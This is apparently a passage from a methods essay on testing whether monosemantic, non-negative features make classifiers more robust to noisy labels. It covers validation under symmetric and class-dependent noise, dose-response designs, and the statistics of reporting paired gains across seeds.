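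For the last row, one could try perhaps ten penalty strengths spread over several orders of magnitude and record accuracy after every epoch. Every arm should get the same grid, which should be extended if the best value lies at an edge.

### Tune on noisy labels

Tuning should use only the data available to someone with noisy labels. Experimenters should corrupt the labels before holding out a tenth of the training images for validation, and should not use the clean test labels until every choice is final.

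With symmetric noise at rate η and K classes, a classifier with true accuracy A agrees with this share of the noisy validation labels on average:

(1 − η)A + η(1 − A)/(K − 1)

A better classifier still has a higher expected score as long as the correct label remains the most common one, but the differences between classifiers shrink. With 100 classes and 90% noise, classifiers with true accuracies of 34.5% and 48.1% have expected scores of 4.0% and 5.3%.

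A tenth of ImageNet-100 is about 12,700 images. At that size, chance moves a noisy score by about 0.19 points, which corresponds to about 2 points of true accuracy. The noisy validation set is therefore about as informative as 570 images with correct labels. That is enough to find a sensible penalty, though not to separate settings that differ by a point. At 30% noise, the error is only about 0.6 points of true accuracy. (Choosing probes this way was much harder with Kantamneni and colleagues' small validation sets.)

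The choice of validation labels can change the size of a gain. In an invented example with a pattern typical of overfitting, accuracy with ordinary features peaks at 46% after three epochs and falls to 34% by epoch 50, while accuracy with non-negative features peaks at 50% and falls only to 48%. The gain from non-negative features is 14 points after 50 epochs, but 4 points if training stops at each peak. Early stopping with clean validation labels would find both peaks almost exactly. With noisy labels, it might miss the sharper peak of the ordinary features by a few epochs, so a user who has only noisy labels would probably see a gain of a little over 4 points.

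Class-dependent noise is harder to handle, because noisy validation labels can favour the worse classifier. Take 100 melanomas and 100 moles, with 40% of the melanomas labelled "mole" and every mole labelled correctly:

| | Melanomas right | Moles right | True accuracy | Agreement with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90 | 80 | 85% | 69% |
| Classifier B | 60 | 98 | 79% | 75% |

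Classifier B scores higher on the noisy labels because it misclassifies more melanomas as moles, which matches the errors in those labels. A few hundred carefully checked labels would help, and every arm should have access to them. More validation data with the same label errors would not fix the problem.

### Vary the dose

If monosemanticity causes robustness, increasing it should increase robustness. The published experiment on the number of active latents varied sparsity but did not measure monosemanticity.

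With an L1 classifier, the simplest approach is to rotate the features gradually, as *Network Dissection* did. This changes sparsity along with alignment but keeps the distances between images fixed. A classifier trained by plain gradient descent would necessarily perform the same at every rotation, so testing it requires differently trained networks. One option is to replace the ReLU in non-negative contrastive learning with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a chosen slope instead of removing them. A slope of 1 gives ordinary contrastive learning, and a slope of 0 gives the non-negative version. Keeping the same number of the largest positive entries in each arm before fitting the classifier prevents sparsity from varying as well.

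Singh used this kind of design to find out why Adam recovered a hidden matrix less accurately than gradient descent. Gradually moving from a separate step size for each weight to a single shared one steadily reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.201.

With five levels of monosemanticity, the gains have a 1 in 120 chance of falling in exactly the predicted order by luck. A clear trend across several pretraining runs would support the claim that training for monosemanticity helps. If the gains follow the average size of the features or the number of working dimensions more closely than they follow monosemanticity, one of those is the better explanation.

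### Report the effect

The experiment should include at least five pretraining runs per arm, each from a different random seed. Each pretrained network counts as one observation, however many times its classifier is refit. Both networks in a pair should get the same corrupted labels and the same order of training images, and the result to report is the difference in their accuracy.

Suppose five pairs give gains of 2.9, 4.4, 3.1, 5.0 and 3.1 points at 30% noise. The average is 3.7 and the standard deviation is 0.94, so the 95% interval is 3.7 ± 2.78 × 0.94/√5, or about 2.5 to 4.9 points. With three pairs and the same average and spread, it would be 1.4 to 6.0. For a gain of one point, it would take about ten pairs for the interval to clearly exclude zero. These intervals don't include sampling error from the choice of test images, which can matter for small gains. An accuracy near 50% on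 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Comparing the arms image by image reduces this error, which is even more important for DecPO because its test sets are small.

An evaluation should first report the gain at a realistic rate of label noise, such as 20% or 30%, and should include class-dependent noise. Results at 90% noise are still useful for studying the mechanism, but they shouldn't be the main result.

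Researchers should choose the main comparison before running any experiments. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reports 40 gains for frozen features, across ten noise rates, two datasets and two methods. If neither method had any effect, about two of the 40 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Dividing the threshold by 40 corrects for this, though it is stricter than necessary when the results are related. Gains as large as those at 90% noise might well pass this stricter test, but many of the smaller ones might not.

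Choosing the best of many settings creates a similar bias, as it may have done with DecPO's layers. Choosing the setting on validation data and reporting only that setting's test accuracy avoids this bias. The selection rule can also affect the conclusion. When Singh chose each optimiser's learning rate for the best recovery, all nine optimisers fell into the predicted groups. With the rate that fitted the training data fastest, Muon fell into the wrong group.
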